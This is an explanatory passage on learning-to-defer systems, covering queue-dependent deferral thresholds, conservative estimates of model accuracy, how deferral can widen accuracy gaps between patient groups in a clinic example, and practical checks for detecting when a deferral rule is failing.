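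*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2025) studies that problem for content moderation. In its model, an AI classifies each post as it arrives, decides whether to send it for human review and chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next. Reviewers can overturn the AI's decision, but a wrong decision does harm while the post waits. The AI also learns from the reviews, so a long queue delays its learning. The paper's algorithm balances errors on posts that nobody reviews against the harm from delay and the errors from having too few reviewed posts to learn from.

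#### A threshold that moves with the queue

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for when a language model should answer a question itself and when it should send it to an expert. The rule compares the expected loss from a wrong model answer with the full loss from deferring, including the expert's time and the extra wait.

The waiting cost is easiest to calculate for the last question of the day. Suppose b questions are already waiting and the expert finishes one question in a share μ of all rounds. Deferring another then adds, on average,

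extra waiting = (b + 1) / μ − 1 rounds

If μ is one half, this delay is 1 round when the queue is empty and 19 rounds when nine questions are waiting. Suppose a round of waiting is as bad as 0.01 errors and the expert's time is not counted. The system should then defer if the model's chance of being right is below 99% when the queue is empty, but only if it is below 81% when nine questions are waiting. Earlier in the day, the system must also count delays to questions that have not yet arrived.

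The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from deferred questions that an expert has answered. If the estimate for one level became too high, the system would stop deferring those questions and get no data to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate. In a planned run of 50,000 questions, if the model's first 20 reviewed answers at some level were all correct, their method would estimate its accuracy at only 52%. If the first 200 were all correct, the estimate would be 94%. The method defers more questions at first and fewer as evidence accumulates, unless the queue is too long.

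They prove that the average extra loss per question, compared with a rule given the true accuracies, shrinks as the run gets longer. In tests on medical and mathematical questions, accounting for the queue helped when the experts were slow and made no difference when they finished every question before the next arrived. But they assume that experts are always right, which leaves out the possibility in the clinic example that a busy grader hurries and makes more mistakes.

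### Gains for one group and losses for another

A deferral rule can raise average accuracy while making decisions worse for some people. Suppose the clinic's grader used to decide every photograph, and the model now decides 80% of them. Of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, right answers | 765 (85%) | 85 (85%) | 850 (85%) |
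| Model on kept photographs | 704 of 720 | 66 of 80 | 770 of 800 |
| Grader on deferred photographs | 137 of 180 | 13 of 20 | 150 of 200 |
| Team, right answers | 841 (93%) | 79 (79%) | 920 (92%) |

The rule defers a fifth of each group, so the deferral rates look fair, but group B fares worse because the model makes more high-confidence errors on its photographs. If the grader read all of group B's photographs, 85 of those readings would be correct and the clinic's total of correct decisions would rise to 926, but the grader would have to do 80 more readings. Team accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If group B grew to a fifth of patients, team accuracy would fall from 92% to about 90.6%, even though the rule treated each group as before.

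In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied five image and text datasets. They found that abstaining on more cases could raise average accuracy on the rest while widening the accuracy gaps between groups, and that it lowered accuracy for some groups. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups. They measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept, so a human's decisions on the other cases might narrow or widen the gaps.

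There is less evidence that includes human decisions. Two examples are Palomba and colleagues' chest X-ray data and Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, both of which showed uneven effects. *FiFAR* (2023) provides a broader test bed, with 50 simulated fraud analysts and 300 scenarios for measuring performance and fairness under limited capacity. But designers choose the biases of simulated analysts, so a simulation can be used to test a method but not to find out how deferral affects real groups.

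### Signs of a failing rule

Pearson, Mou, Zhang and Saketos, with their colleagues, all rely on simulation for their results. One reason, according to Alves, Leitão and colleagues in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, is that collecting expert decisions is expensive. The figures on radiologists' accuracy at different hours come from real people, but not from a deferral system in use. A clinic therefore can't assume a repaired rule will hold and has to watch for signs that it is failing.

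The most direct way to detect a change in the cases is to have specialists read a random sample of the photographs that the model keeps. In the example with the new camera, the model's error rate on these rises from 3.75% to 10%. If the clinic checks 100 of them and treats 8 or more errors as a warning, it has a 79% chance of noticing the change and about a 3% chance of a false alarm. Such a change is far harder to detect in breast screening, where these errors are much rarer. A change in the distribution of the model's confidence, or a rise in the share of unfamiliar photographs, can give an earlier warning but doesn't measure accuracy.

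The clinic can check its graders by mixing in photographs with known answers and comparing accuracy by hour and by the number of cases already read. Mou and colleagues point out that a rule that has stopped deferring to a tired grader gets no evidence when the grader recovers, so it needs to keep deferring a few cases to that grader. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does this by choosing at random, in a small share of cases, among all the experts and the model's possible answers. A clinic should not give patients random diagnoses, but it can limit the random choices to extra deferrals. Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use records of individual accuracy to monitor staff, and recommend using such records only for deferral.

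To monitor the grader's capacity, the clinic should track the backlog, the longest wait and the time the grader spends on each photograph. A stable backlog alone does not show that the rule is working, because the grader can keep up by reading faster. If reading times fall, the clinic should check accuracy on the known photographs before it raises the deferral rate.

The clinic should run each of these checks separately for each group of patients. A random sample of 100 kept photographs would include only about 10 from group B and, on average, fewer than 2 of the model's errors on them. To find out how the rule performs on group B, the clinic would have to sample that group's photographs at a higher rate than the rest.
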